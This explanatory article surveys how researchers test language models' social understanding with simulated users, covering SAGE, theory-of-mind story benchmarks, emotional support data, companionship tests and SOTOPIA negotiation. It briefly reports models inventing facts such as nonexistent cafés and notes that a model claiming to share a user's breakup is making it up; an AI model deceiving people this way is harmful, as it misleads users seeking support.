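# Testing the social understanding of language models with simulated users

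## What a simulated-user test of social understanding is

A simulated-user test of social understanding measures how well a language model deals with people by having it talk to a second language model that plays a person. The second model is given a written description of that person's personality, problem and unspoken wish. Each conversation ends with a number that represents how the person would feel about it, and the tested model's score is the average of these numbers over many conversations. *Sentient Agent as a Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes one such test, SAGE, built at the Chinese technology company Tencent.

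In an invented example, a nurse named Maya writes that a colleague keeps calling in sick and that she has covered eleven of the colleague's shifts since spring. She asks whether she should go to the manager. According to her description, which the model under test never sees, she has already decided to go, and tonight she wants somebody to hear how worn out she is. One model answers with a sound five-step plan that begins with a log of the shifts and ends with a meeting. Maya's score drops from its starting value of 50 out of 100 to 43, and she replies only that she knows how to book a meeting. Another model answers that eleven shifts is a lot to carry for someone else, and asks what last weekend was like. Her score rises from 50 to 57, and she starts to talk about Sunday night.

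Suppose one line of the description is different, and Maya sees the manager at nine tomorrow and wants to know what to bring. The five-step plan now raises her score, and the question about her weekend wastes her time. Her opening message can be identical in both versions, so a model that is always warm or always practical should do badly in one of them. To do well in both, it has to work out from her later messages which Maya it is talking to.

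The tested model is the one that answers Maya, and the simulated user is the model that plays her. The profile is the text that describes her, and the hidden intention is her unspoken wish. Zhang and colleagues call the simulated user a "sentient agent", but the name does not imply that it feels anything. In SAGE, the simulated user produces the emotion score, which is the number from 0 to 100. Other tests use ratings from an outside judge, a language model that reads the transcript but took no part in the conversation.

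### Theory of mind and the two meanings of "higher-order"

Spotting what Maya wants takes theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want, intend or feel, even when it differs from one's own view. Psychologists usually test it with false beliefs. Arslan, Taatgen and Verbrugge (2017), in *Five-Year-Olds’ Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks*, give a typical story. Murat puts his chocolate in a drawer and leaves the room. While he is away, his sister Ayla moves it to the toy box. Murat comes back wanting his chocolate, and children are asked where he will look. The correct answer is the drawer, because he doesn't know the chocolate has been moved. Most three-year-olds say the toy box, because that is where the chocolate is. Children begin to answer correctly at around four.

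The story becomes much harder if Murat passes the window and sees Ayla move the chocolate, but Ayla doesn't notice him. The child is then asked where Ayla thinks Murat will look. The answer is still the drawer, but the child now has to track a belief about a belief, because Ayla thinks that Murat thinks the chocolate is there. Children need another one to three years before they can do this. Psychologists call it second-order theory of mind, and "higher-order" usually means this kind of nesting at two or more levels. The nested states can be emotions and desires as well as beliefs. *Desires and beliefs*, a study of preschool and school-age children, reports that earlier research had not established the order in which children master them.

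Zhang and colleagues use the phrase "higher-order social cognition" more broadly, to mean noticing faint emotional cues, modelling what the other person believes and wants, and replying with empathy that fits the situation instead of stock reassurance. None of that requires nesting. Recognising that Maya wants someone to listen takes a single step. A tested model might take a second step and predict that Maya will think it isn't listening if it sends her a plan, but her score would look the same if the model just habitually asked people about their weekends. A high score in SAGE is therefore evidence about a model's conduct in supportive conversations, but only weak evidence that the model can follow beliefs about beliefs.

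### One run from start to finish

SAGE's published prompts show every step of a run in order. First, a language model creates the simulated user from an age, some personality traits and three sentences that somebody might say while chatting with a friend. It gives this character a name, a job, hobbies, habits and a way of talking.

Next it receives a topic, such as how to break up with a partner, and a hidden intention, such as wanting an attentive listener. It writes a backstory that covers what happened and when, who is in conflict with whom, and what the character has already tried. The instructions rank the hidden intention above getting specific advice, so a character with a practical question may not care much about the answer. The backstory also describes which kinds of reply will improve the character's mood and which will worsen it. This is something like an answer key, but written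 in prose that the simulated user has to interpret.

When the conversation begins, the tested model gets a one-sentence instruction to be an emotionally intelligent conversation partner who makes users comfortable or happy, or gives them the help they need. It does not see the profile. Zhang and colleagues kept the instruction short to limit their own influence on how the model talks.

After each reply from the tested model, the simulated user revises the emotion score by at most 10 points either way, writes down private thoughts that explain the change, and then composes its next message. It may hint at what it needs but may not volunteer the hidden intention. The simulated user says thank you and goodbye if the score reaches 100, and breaks off the conversation if it falls below 10. The last score is the result of the run. The main experiment has 100 such scenarios, and DeepSeek-V3 plays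 the user in all of them.

Real runs are messier than Maya's. In one published example, a user complains that social events are lively but something is missing. GPT-4o-Latest, an OpenAI model, replied with a few sentences about a blank space waiting to be filled and asked which piece was missing. The emotion score after that reply was 50. It was 30 after a chatty message from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which compared the user's emptiness to gaps in its own data, and 35 after a sympathetic and slightly whimsical reply from DeepSeek-R1. OpenAI's o3 sent a numbered list of four "gaps" with exercises for closing them, the kind of answer that did badly with Maya, and the score was 45. The user's first mention of a blind date that had gone badly also came after o3's list. These are single turns from one scenario, so they are weak evidence about which model is better, but they do show that the simulated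 user doesn't simply prefer warmth to advice.

### Why researchers simulate the user

Story questions are very useful because everybody knows the right answer. Wrong answers can also show what kind of mistake was made, more clearly than an emotion score of 43 can. In Arslan and colleagues' version, the children's mother later finds the chocolate and moves it again, to the TV stand. A child who ignores beliefs altogether will say "TV stand", while a child who follows what Murat believes, but not what Ayla thinks he believes, will say "toy box". Among 72 five- and six-year-olds, only 17% of answers were right, and 65% of the wrong ones followed Murat's belief.

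But a story question ends once the child has answered, and the child never has to talk to Murat. In *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI*, Parks, Atluru and colleagues (2025) argue that much of what counts as emotional skill appears only over several turns: repairing a clumsy remark, keeping up rapport, responding as someone's distress grows. The chatbot company Inflection AI, which has an obvious interest in the subject, funded the paper, though the argument doesn't depend on its backing. The researchers also hold that an AI system can do these things to varying degrees without feeling anything, so a test can measure the skill without addressing whether the system is conscious.

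The test needs a conversation partner that responds to the tested model. A recorded conversation can't provide this, because the person in it was answering somebody else, and their next line stays the same however good or bad the model's reply is.

People could play the users, but they would have to hold a lot of conversations. Tencent's SAGE compares 18 models over 100 scenarios, which takes 1,800 conversations, and every new model adds another 100. A Columbia University project with the same name, DAPLab's *SAGE* (2025), simulates the customers of businesses. It responds to the same problem, since judging an AI system over many turns normally requires human assessors.

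Public rankings such as Arena already collect human opinion in bulk by having people compare answers from different models and vote for the one they prefer. Zhang and colleagues object that such rankings measure usefulness on tasks and leave out how a model relates to the person. Some of their results fit this objection. GPT-4.1 ranked ninth on Arena but second in SAGE, while OpenAI's o1 ranked twelfth on Arena and 17th of the 18 models in SAGE.

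They go further and call social cognition "orthogonal to generic helpfulness", but their own figures count against this. Ranking the 18 models by each of the two published scores gives a rank correlation of about 0.77, where 1 would mean identical orders and 0 no relation. Models that people like in general mostly do well with SAGE's simulated users too. Where the two rankings differ, the disagreement alone can't show which is closer to social skill. A better, more modest criticism of Arena is that a vote for the better answer mixes accuracy, style and tact, so tact can't be measured separately from the total.

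### Older simulated users

Simulated users are much older than today's chatbots. Engineers who built spoken dialogue systems, such as those that look up restaurants for callers, wanted the systems to learn by trial and error, which takes far more conversations than volunteers will sit through. Schatzmann and Young (2009), in *The Hidden Agenda User Simulation Model*, built a simulated tourist for this purpose. Its goal consists of constraints on the venue (a bar, in the centre, serving beer) and facts to obtain (name, address, phone number). It also has an agenda, which is a stack of things still to say, with the goodbye at the bottom. At each turn it takes one or more items off the top and says them. The system's replies add new items to the stack. If the system offers a place without beer, for example, a correction can go on top and be said next.

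"Hidden" is a statistical term here. Recordings of real users contain what they said but not what they still planned to say, so Schatzmann and Young treated the agenda as an unobserved variable and used the recorded conversations to estimate how it changes. They compared their simulator with an earlier one that had the same kind of agenda but ran on handwritten rules. Neither simulator had a secret motive like those SAGE gives its characters, and the tourist openly asks for a bar with beer.

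In their experiments, a dialogue system practised on about 150,000 simulated conversations, and each measurement in the simulated tests used 15,000 more. The test with real people used 216 conversations with 36 volunteers. A conversation earned 100 points if the system found the right venue and supplied every fact the user asked for, less one point per turn.

The simulations correctly predicted that a system trained on the data-driven simulator would beat one trained on the rule-based simulator, but the predicted scores were far off. When the system made few recognition errors, it scored about 80 points in conversations with real people, whereas the rule-based simulator had predicted about 95 and the data-driven one less than 60. The simulations also suggested that training with artificial recognition errors would help, but it didn't improve most measures with real people.

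Language models removed the need for slots and stacks. A page of prose can now describe the user, who can talk about a failing marriage as easily as a bar. In SOTOPIA, a 2023 test, language models act out social scenes and a judge model rates what they say. In SAGE, the simulated user does the rating. The basis of the score also changed. Schatzmann and Young could check a database to see whether the bar served beer, but there is no record to check Maya's 57 against. Her score depends on how one language model reads a description that another wrote.

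## Deciding what to measure: questions about minds or conduct in conversation

A researcher who wants to know whether a model understands Maya could show it the transcript and ask what she wants. The profile contains the right answer, so marking is easy and nobody has to interpret a score of 57. But models quite often don't act on what they can correctly answer about people, so it is worth testing them in whole conversations, as SAGE does.

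### Story tests and where current models stand

Most tests of theory of mind in language models are short stories with questions. In one well-known study, GPT-4 solved 75% of a set of false-belief tasks much like the one about Murat's chocolate. According to *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025), this matched the performance of six-year-olds.

*HI-TOM* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) also tests more deeply nested beliefs. It uses generated stories in which five characters enter a room, move an object between containers and leave one by one. In half of the stories, some characters then lie about where the object is. The hardest question about each story has four levels, such as "Where does Emma think Aiden thinks Charlotte thinks Benjamin thinks the pear is?" In June 2023, GPT-4 answered about 59% of the questions correctly, but it hardly ever answered every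 question about a story correctly.

Street, Siy and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, reached a much more favourable conclusion. They wrote seven stories of about 200 words, with true-or-false statements about the facts and about what the characters think of each other's thoughts. They collected 29,259 answers from British adults and queried GPT-4 in January 2024. Overall, GPT-4's performance did not differ significantly from the adults'. On the statements with the most deeply nested thoughts, it was right 92.9% of the time, against 82.1% for the adults. Street and colleagues present this as better than adult performance, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The adult figure is also based on the majority answer to each statement, which may be more or less accurate than a typical person's.

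Some of the disagreement comes from how studies count orders of belief. Street and colleagues count the reader's own thought as the first order, so "Emma believes the pear is in the crate" is second-order for them and first-order in Hi-ToM. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a bigger problem, which is that many deeply nested questions take less reasoning to answer than their nesting suggests. Suppose Murat and Ayla stand side by side and watch the chocolate go into the toy box. Asking where Ayla thinks Murat thinks it is still involves two beliefs, but one event settles both, so anyone who saw that event can answer without tracking the two people separately. If Murat instead peeks unseen through the window, Ayla's belief comes from moving the chocolate, and her belief about his comes from his putting it in the drawer, so the answer depends on two separate events.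 The paper calls the number of separate events the effective order. Only three of Hi-ToM's 120 fourth-order questions have an effective order of four, and the average is about two.

They then wrote stories in which every level depends on its own event. When four leading models had to answer directly, they averaged 73.5% on first-order questions and 20.0% on fourth-order ones. GPT-6 Sol, the best of the four, fell from 92.0% to 32.5%. Extended thinking raised the fourth-order average to 60.5%. People scored 6.7% on fourth-order questions, though they couldn't reread the stories and saw only three of them.

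On Hi-ToM, GPT-6 Sol now scores 80.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 79.8% with step-by-step prompting. These scores are closer to the highest achievable score than they look, because some of the official answers are inconsistent. Every question appears twice in the data, in two prompt formats, and the two copies have different official answers for 138 of the 600 questions. A model that always answers both copies the same way therefore can't score more than 88.5% across them.

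On first-order inferences like the one about Maya, step-by-step prompting brings the four models' average to about 90%, even in the new stories. Maya's wish is vaguer than the location of a pear, but simple questions about what somebody thinks may soon fail to distinguish between the best models.

### Predicting a person and responding to one

Even a perfect score would not show what a model does with the answer. In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to a particular partner during an interaction. Psychologists can ask people questions instead of observing their conduct because people who can predict somebody's behaviour generally use the prediction. Riemer and colleagues argue that nobody should assume the same of language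 models.

In their simplest experiment, a model plays 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that makes the same move every time. A win adds one point and a loss subtracts one. They measure functional theory of mind as regret, the points the best possible player would earn minus the points the model earns. Winning every round gives a regret of 0 per round, and random play gives 1. Llama-2 70B, an open model from 2023, predicted its opponent's next move correctly 96.8% of the time, yet its regret was 0.97 per round. If it had played the move that beats each move it predicted, its regret would have been about 0.05.

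Llama-2 is long out of date, but much stronger models show milder versions of the same gap. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) uses two-sentence stories about ordinary life. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to say whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and, once told that she paid, whether that was reasonable. GPT-5 was right 98.5% of the time about what people like Mary know, 64.4% about what they do next, and 40.0% about whether their behaviour was reasonable. Guessing would give 50%, so GPT-5 tended to judge people unreasonable for ignoring things they had no way of knowing.

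Reminding a model of its own answer about what Mary knows can help a lot. With the reminder, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 67.0% to 96.9% at predicting what people would do, and from 24.9% to 84.1% at judging whether the action was reasonable. The model evidently had the relevant fact and wasn't using it. The reminder helped GPT-4o less, raising its accuracy on the judgements only from 15.3% to 42.2%.

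*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) reports an even wider gap for the small model Llama-3.1-8B. The model recognised what the characters knew 99.4% of the time but correctly predicted their behaviour 28.9% of the time, or 63.2% with a reminder. Gu and colleagues had measured the same model on the same stories at 88.1% and 38.5%. Both studies found a gap, but its size seems to depend a good deal on how researchers pose and score the questions.

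Predicting what Mary will do is still literal theory of mind by Riemer and colleagues' definition, because she isn't the model's partner and the model doesn't have to act. *EnactToM* (2026) does require models to act, by coordinating with other agents. On its hard tasks, seven leading models averaged 45.0% on questions about beliefs, but none completed any task in all three attempts, though Gemini-Pro succeeded in 6.7% of individual attempts. A similar failure with Maya would be to answer correctly that she wants somebody to listen and then send her the five-step plan. A model can also fail an *EnactToM* task through poor planning, even if it has taken its partner's beliefs into account.

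### Whether better story scores improve conversations

If skill with stories carried over to conversation, making a model better at stories would make it a better conversation partner. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* with GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, using four methods that other researchers had developed to improve theory of mind.

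Two of the methods change only the prompt. Foresee and Reflect has the model consider how a situation might develop before it answers. Perspective Taking has it reduce the story to what the person in question could perceive. The remaining methods change the model itself, through supervised fine-tuning on example answers or reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Gong and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning on GPT-4o because of limits on fine-tuning it. They adapted the prompts to conversation and rewrote the training stories in the first person. The methods improved both models' scores on existing story tests.

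The researchers then simulated conversations on nine tasks. Seven had a definite goal: three levels of mathematics, physics, moral questions, programming and document editing. No method produced a statistically significant gain on these seven. Across the mathematics, physics and moral questions, GPT-4o started at 83.18%, and its score changed by between −0.55 and +0.25 points. Its accuracy on the moral questions, where one might most expect theory of mind to help, rose by up to 4.29 points, but this was not significant either. Llama's physics score dropped significantly, by 6.55 points, after supervised fine-tuning.

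Some of the methods helped on the other two tasks, counselling and emotional support. Both prompting methods raised GPT-4o's overall score on the counselling benchmark from 7.37 to 7.58. This 0.21-point gain was the largest on either task, and it was small but statistically reliable. Llama gained at most 0.12 points overall, from Perspective Taking. Both kinds of training significantly lowered Llama's marks for ethical conduct, by as much as 0.40 points in the emotional-support conversations.

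Gong and colleagues also recruited 100 people to discuss a problem that mattered to them, such as a job crisis or academic pressure, for three rounds. In each round, participants ranked unlabelled replies from versions of one base model, and the conversation continued from their favourite. Kendall's W measures how much the rankings agree, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical orders. It was 0.015 for the GPT-4o versions and 0.004 for the Llama versions, and neither differs reliably from zero. Among the GPT-4o versions, the Foresee and Reflect version ranked first most often, at 29.1%, compared with 21.9% for the unmodified model. With four versions, chance would give 25%.

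Gong and colleagues suggest that the improvements are too small for people to notice. They also point out that people want different things from a conversation, but this can't be the whole explanation. If a method had helped a model work out what each person wanted, people with different wishes should still have ranked it first.

The procedure may also have hidden some differences. Each round continued from the favourite reply, so a version that was slow to please but good at drawing people out would have got little credit for that skill. The rankings are therefore better evidence about single replies than about how a model handles a whole conversation.

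Both base models are also from 2024, and neither has the extended thinking that made such a difference on You and colleagues' stories. A current model that reasons before it replies might carry more of what it can infer into conversation. Gong and colleagues tested methods taken from work on stories, so their results don't cover training on conversations themselves, or show whether a model with far better story scores than another would also be the better listener. But anyone who wants to use story scores instead of conversations would now have to show that the scores are an adequate substitute.

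### Why a contented user proves little about inference

Conversation tests have the opposite weakness. A model can raise Maya's score without understanding what she wants, as with the habitual question about weekends.

Language models have a standard way of comforting people. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) sorts the content of supportive replies into ten tactics, such as paraphrasing, validating feelings and giving advice. One template, which starts with paraphrasing and validating and then gives advice or information, fitted 83–90% of the replies that three models wrote to 101 Reddit posts. Raters still gave these replies about 4.2 for empathy, against 3.7 for replies by people with a background in psychology. The models rarely asked questions, and GPT-4 Turbo did so in 5.9% of its replies.

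Those raters judged single replies to other people's posts. People can tire of the pattern over several turns, and participants in *MATE* (2025) noticed that GPT-4o gave them the same validation whatever they had disclosed. A simulated user might notice this too, but only if the model playing it responds to repeated stock sympathy as people do.

The mix of users also affects how well a generally warm model scores. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model that is warm to everybody scores 80 with users who want to be heard and 40 with users who want advice, while a more attentive model scores 75 with both. If four in five users want to be heard, the averages are 72 and 75, and a test with 100 conversations could easily miss the difference. With an even split, the averages are 60 and 75. Training can favour an all-purpose reply in the same way, because, as *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*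 (2026) notes, learning from users whose types are hidden in theory optimises for the average user.

In *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, Ariel and Laban (2026) separate warmth from help by asking raters to ignore every purely supportive sentence in a reply and judge whether the rest is a complete answer. In scenarios with a practical obstacle, such as an eligibility rule that the user doesn't meet, the failure rate ranged from 0% to 37.7% across 18 models. They also wrote 35 scenarios in which emotional support was the goal, and there the typical mistake was to solve problems nobody had asked about. The worst model did this 41.9% of the time, and some models that almost never failed at practical help often made this mistake.

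That benchmark scores models on the goal the user states, not a hidden one like Maya's, so a model may understand the request and still fail because it answers in its usual way.

### The same opening with two hidden intentions

The two versions of Maya suggest a way to separate inference from warmth. Each scenario would come as a pair of users with the same name, job, history, manner of speaking and opening message, differing only in their hidden intention. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) explains that psychologists already distinguish the two Mayas' ways of seeking help: venting is open-ended and aims at release and acknowledgement, while advice-seeking is forward-looking and aims at a solution. The tested model would talk to each Maya several times because results vary by chance between runs.

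The model's first reply can't depend on which Maya it is talking to, because it has seen only the shared opening. Any consistent difference in score at that point comes from the two Mayas' different preferences, and that difference can serve as a baseline. Only later replies can provide evidence that the model has worked out Maya's intention.

Researchers could measure whether a model adapts to Maya's intention by scoring each later reply twice, once with the Maya who received it and once with a copy of her that has the other intention. Suppose the replies to the Maya who wants to be heard get 70 from her and 50 from her copy, while the replies to the Maya who wants practical help get 72 and 48. The matched scores average 71 and the mismatched scores 49, and the 22-point difference measures the model's adaptation. A model that sends both Mayas the same kind words gets a difference close to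 zero, however much they both like them. The measure is imperfect because each copy inherits a conversation in which the original Maya has already hinted at a wish that doesn't match the copy's.

Riemer and colleagues use a similar swap to test whether a game rewards adaptation. They take the best strategy against one opponent and play it against another. In rock-paper-scissors, where each opponent repeats one randomly chosen move, the borrowed strategy may win, tie or lose, which puts it zero, one or two points below the best result. The average shortfall is one point per round, so the game does reward adaptation. The same check would identify bad pairs of Mayas. If one reply that acknowledges her exhaustion and adds a short plan satisfies them both, the pair can't show whether a model has told them apart.

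The hints also need to be written carefully. An opening message may reveal almost nothing about what a person wants, so the two Mayas' later messages have to differ. If the practical Maya asks outright what to bring to the meeting, the test mostly measures whether the model answers a direct question. If neither Maya hints at what she wants, even a very perceptive listener has to guess. Researchers could estimate how much the hints reveal by having people read the conversations without the profiles and measuring how often they identify the right Maya.

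Asking the model what it thinks Maya wants would also help. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) includes a prompt that asks a model to estimate how much a user is seeking emotional support, companionship, a sense of belonging, or information and guidance. Researchers could use this prompt after every turn in a separate copy of the conversation, because in the original it might work like Gu and colleagues' reminders and change the next reply. A model that correctly answers "emotional support" but sends the plan anyway has trouble acting on what it can infer. If the model answers incorrectly and Maya is still delighted, the score probably reflects the model's general warmth. Researchers could also count how many hidden facts a model uncovers, although it might uncover many by asking every user the same questions.

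## Choosing the conversations: emotional support, companionship and negotiation

Maya and whoever answers her both want her to feel better. In other conversations, the two people want different things, as when a buyer and a seller negotiate a price, or there is no distress to relieve, as when a friend shares good news. A test that only simulates users like Maya can't show how a model handles these conversations, so the choice of conversations limits what a score can mean before anyone has written a profile.

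### Emotional support

These tests usually use emotional support conversations, in which someone in distress talks to a helper who acts like a friend or peer, not a therapist. *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) defined this as a task for computers. It describes the person seeking help by their problem, their emotion and the emotion's intensity from 1 to 5, none of which the helper knows at the start. The conversation succeeds if the intensity is lower at the end. SAGE's emotion score is a finer-grained version of this measure.

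Their emotional support conversation (ESC) framework adapts the psychologist Clara Hill's theory of helping skills. In Hill's theory, the helper explores the problem, leads the person to a new understanding of themselves, and then helps them decide what to do. Liu, Zheng and colleagues replaced the middle stage, which Hill calls insight, with comforting, because they thought reinterpreting somebody's behaviour and feelings was too difficult and risky for inexperienced helpers. They also left out "challenging", the skill of pointing out contradictions or irrational beliefs. The stages in ESC are exploration, comforting and action, though helpers can move back and forth between them as needed.

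The framework offers seven strategies within these stages. Asking questions, restating what the person said and reflecting their feelings back all help establish what is wrong. Affirmation and reassurance give comfort, as does self-disclosure, in which the helper mentions a similar experience. Suggestions and information help the person act. Saying "eleven shifts sounds exhausting" to Maya would reflect her feelings, and asking "could you keep a log?" would be a suggestion. An eighth label, "others", covers remarks such as thanks and good wishes.

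To collect examples, the researchers trained crowdworkers as helpers, and 425 of 5,449 applicants passed the training. The resulting collection, ESConv, has 1,053 conversations averaging 29.8 messages, and each helper message is labeled with its strategy. The people seeking help chose from five kinds of problem: ongoing depression, a job crisis, a breakup, trouble with friends and academic pressure. The average intensity of their distress dropped from 4.04 to 2.14. This drop is weak evidence of how often peer support works, because improvement was one of the criteria for keeping a conversation.

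Other researchers soon built on this work, and *Emotional Supporters often Use Multiple Strategies in a Single Turn* (2025) traces a range of support systems to the framework and its data. ESConv was appealing because it gave researchers a clear task, public examples and a score from before and after each conversation, without requiring therapists.

Early evidence also suggested that the flow of the conversation matters, as even a good suggestion can come too early. Liu, Zheng and colleagues had people talk to two versions of a small model. One predicted a suitable strategy before each reply, while the other picked strategies at random, in the proportions found in ESConv. Across 100 conversations, people preferred the first version's support 56 times and the second's 36 times.

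Liu, Zheng and colleagues define effective support as identifying the problem, comforting the person and providing solutions or suggestions, and they doubt that comfort alone is enough. The framework fits Maya less well when she wants to be heard, because a suggestion then lowers her score. SAGE allows for people like her by giving each simulated user one of eight hidden intentions.

Self-disclosure, which makes up 9.4% of the helpers' messages in ESConv, doesn't fully suit language models either. A crowdworker who writes "I feel the same way" may well be telling the truth, but a language model that claims to have gone through a similar breakup is making it up.

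### Support that depends on facts

Practical help, unlike comfort, can be factually wrong. If Maya wants somewhere quiet to eat after a night shift, a useful answer depends on which city she is in and what is open. Sui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built *TEA-Bench* to test this kind of support, and it lets the tested model look things up.

The scenarios are based on situations in ExTES, an existing collection of emotional support conversations. The researchers kept situations with descriptions of more than 30 words. A language model then inferred a plausible local time, city and type of place for each, and a map service supplied real coordinates. After checking the results by hand, the researchers had 81 scenarios. The tested model can choose whether to use any of its 31 tools, which include maps, weather, news, Wikipedia, Reddit and music search. Weather, news and Reddit searches return results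 for the time of the scenario, not the day of the test, so that every model is tested under the same conditions.

There are two types of simulated user. Action-oriented users cope by doing something and may not say at first what is wrong, while emotion-oriented users want validation before they will accept practical suggestions. The two Mayas differ in a similar way. A separate language model checks each reply for places, times, events and other outside facts that came from neither the user nor a tool. If it finds any, the simulated user expresses doubt in its next message.

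Tools raised the average support score of eight of the nine models that Sui and colleagues tested. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score rose the most, from 66.7 to 77.5 out of 100, and the share of its factual content that counted as invented fell from 65% to 21%. Qwen3-14B's score dropped slightly, from 76.8 to 76.4, though it also produced less invented content.

Some of the reduction follows from the definition. A claim counts as invented if the checker can't trace it, even if it is true, so when a model without tools correctly remembers a famous park, that still counts as invention. A model can also score well by making few factual claims. With tools, 7% of Qwen3-8B's factual content counted as invented, against 35% for Qwen-plus, but only about 52% of Qwen3-8B's replies contained any factual claim, against 83% for Qwen-plus.

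When the model recommends a café that doesn't exist, the simulated Maya becomes doubtful at once because a checker with access to the tool results has flagged the reply. A real person would probably thank the model and discover the mistake when she got there. TEA-Bench is therefore a reasonable test of whether advice has a factual basis, but its users are better informed than real people, who might stay satisfied for longer with a model that invents things convincingly.

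### Companionship

People also talk to AI systems for company, and often they aren't asking for help at all. Liu, Chai and colleagues (2026) designed *CompanionBench* for these conversations. Its 17 scenarios fall into seven clusters:

- relationships: partners, decisions about dating, friends, and the family one grew up in
- loss and loneliness: chronic loneliness, and grief
- life domains: work, study, money and health
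- identity: gender roles, and minority experience
- self and existence: questions about meaning
- safety: acute crisis, including suicidal thoughts
- shared time: talking about a hobby in depth, small everyday joys, and idle company.

The researchers drew up a first list of topics from psychological theory, then revised it after labelling real conversations between people and an AI companion. The first list left out friendships, which turned out to be a common topic. It also had a separate category for celebrating achievements, which they split among work, study and questions of meaning. Because the same topic could be happy or sad (a breakup can be a relief, for example), they moved mood from the scenario to the simulated user's profile.

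Liu, Chai and colleagues used the real conversations to help decide which topics to include, but did not copy their proportions. In the real conversations, 47.7% were about partners, and 93% of the users were women. The researchers gave each topic at least 30 of the 1,000 places in the final set and divided the rest according to the square root of each topic's share, so a topic 49 times as common as another gets only seven times as many of the remaining places. In the final set, 10.8% of the cases are about partners, and 66.8% have women as users.

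They also balanced the cases by attachment style, which describes how people approach closeness. Secure people are comfortable relying on others. Preoccupied people want a lot of closeness and worry about losing it. Fearful-avoidant people want closeness but expect to get hurt, and dismissive-avoidant people prefer to rely on themselves. Preoccupied users made up 65% of the source conversations and still make up 56.8% of the final set, while dismissive-avoidant users make up 9.4%. The results therefore depend mostly on how a model handles users who are eager to connect, and relatively little on how it handles users who keep pulling away.

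The 1,000 cases form 500 pairs, each with a Chinese and an English version. Each of 417 pairs derives from one real conversation, and the researchers synthesised the other 83 to fill gaps. For the 417, annotators extracted the events, the user's profile and the opening message, then a language model rewrote the material and people reviewed it. The tested model is given only the user's age and gender and a summary of any earlier chats. It then replies 20 times, while a disclosure gate controls how much the user reveals.

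The results suggest that different topics mostly don't favour different models, which makes the choice of topics less important than it could have been. Scores did vary by scenario, with a gap between the easiest and the hardest of 0.57 points on a ten-point scale in English and 0.88 in Chinese. Models did well with grief and everyday joys, and worse with work, study, money, health and casual companionship. Liu, Chai and colleagues think the difference depends on whether the user shares a feeling or brings a problem for the model to solve.

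The order of the 28 models hardly changed between scenarios. Rankings from single scenarios had correlations of 0.82 to 0.98 with the overall ranking, and the lowest values came from scenarios with few users, where chance has more effect. Someone who only wants to know which companion model is best could apparently test fewer scenarios. However, every scenario used the same simulated-user model and the same judge, so some of the consistency may come from their biases. All the scenarios also involve companionship, so the results don't show whether a good companion model can also negotiate.

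### Characters with conflicting goals

In *SOTOPIA*, by Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023), models or people play two characters who meet, each with a private goal. Neither character is there to serve the other. Their goals may be compatible, opposed or somewhere in between, so the conversations test mixed motives, in which each side has reasons both to cooperate and to compete.

GPT-4 generated most of the material, and the researchers checked and corrected it. The 40 characters are aged 21 to 63, and each has an occupation, personality traits, moral values, a decision-making style and a secret. The 90 scenarios draw on earlier collections of everyday social situations and of bargaining over second-hand goods. Each scenario is used with five pairs of characters, which makes 450 tasks.

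The characters' relationship determines how much they know about each other. Friends, relatives and romantic partners see each other's whole profile except the secret, acquaintances see a few public facts, and strangers see nothing. No character sees the other's goal. On each turn, a character can speak, make a gesture, do something physical, stay silent or leave. The scene ends after at most 20 turns.

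In one scenario, a seller offers a new black 64GB Samsung Galaxy S8 for $650. Both characters know that the seller has six of these phones, bought them for a company that turned out not to need them, is willing to take a loss and will give a discount on more than one. The buyer, Giselle Rousseau, is a 21-year-old art student with a private target of $454. The seller, Zane Bennett, is a 38-year-old graphic designer with a private target of $610. Each faces a penalty for agreeing to a price much worse than their target and gets a bonus for a better one.

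In the published conversation, a person plays Giselle and wants only one phone. Zane repeats the price of $650 and praises the phone. Giselle objects that a shop would charge about the same and include a warranty. Zane comes down to $620 and says this is slightly above his target, revealing to Giselle how little further he thinks he can lower the price. Giselle offers $400, arguing that nobody can be sure where the phones came from or whether they are new.

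The characters' target prices are $156 apart, so no price satisfies both. Unless one of them compromises, they won't reach a deal. Zane's remark about his target would count as openness in an emotional support conversation, but in this negotiation it weakens his position. A model that is habitually candid will keep making this mistake.

Zhou and colleagues have GPT-4 score each character on seven dimensions. Goal completion, believability and new knowledge run from 0 to 10. Effects on the relationship and on the character's finances run from −5 to 5, since a conversation can harm either. Keeping secrets and following social rules run from −10 to 0, so a character can only lose points on them. GPT-4's goal scores agree with people's better than its other scores do. Separate scores are useful because Giselle might get the phone for $450 by insulting Zane, which would help her finances but hurt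 their relationship.

On 20 especially difficult tasks, people talking with GPT-4 scored 5.95 for goal completion, while GPT-4 scored 4.85 when talking with people. GPT-4 sometimes opened the phone negotiation by offering its target of $454, so any further bargaining could only push the price above it. It also tended to restate what the other person had said before answering, and used 45.5 words per turn where people used 16.8. Restating is one of the strategies in the ESC framework and may help Maya feel heard, but it doesn't help a buyer get a lower price. Today's models may well negotiate better than this 2023 version of GPT-4, but emotional support and negotiation still require different behavior.

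In one scenario that isn't a contest, a character has to get a romantic partner to stop texting during video calls. Zhou and colleagues point out that an appeal to good manners might work on a partner who values conformity, while a more caring partner might respond better to hearing that the texting hurts. The model playing the character can see the partner's personality, so the scenario tests whether it uses what it knows about someone. With a stranger, it would have to work out the personality from the conversation.

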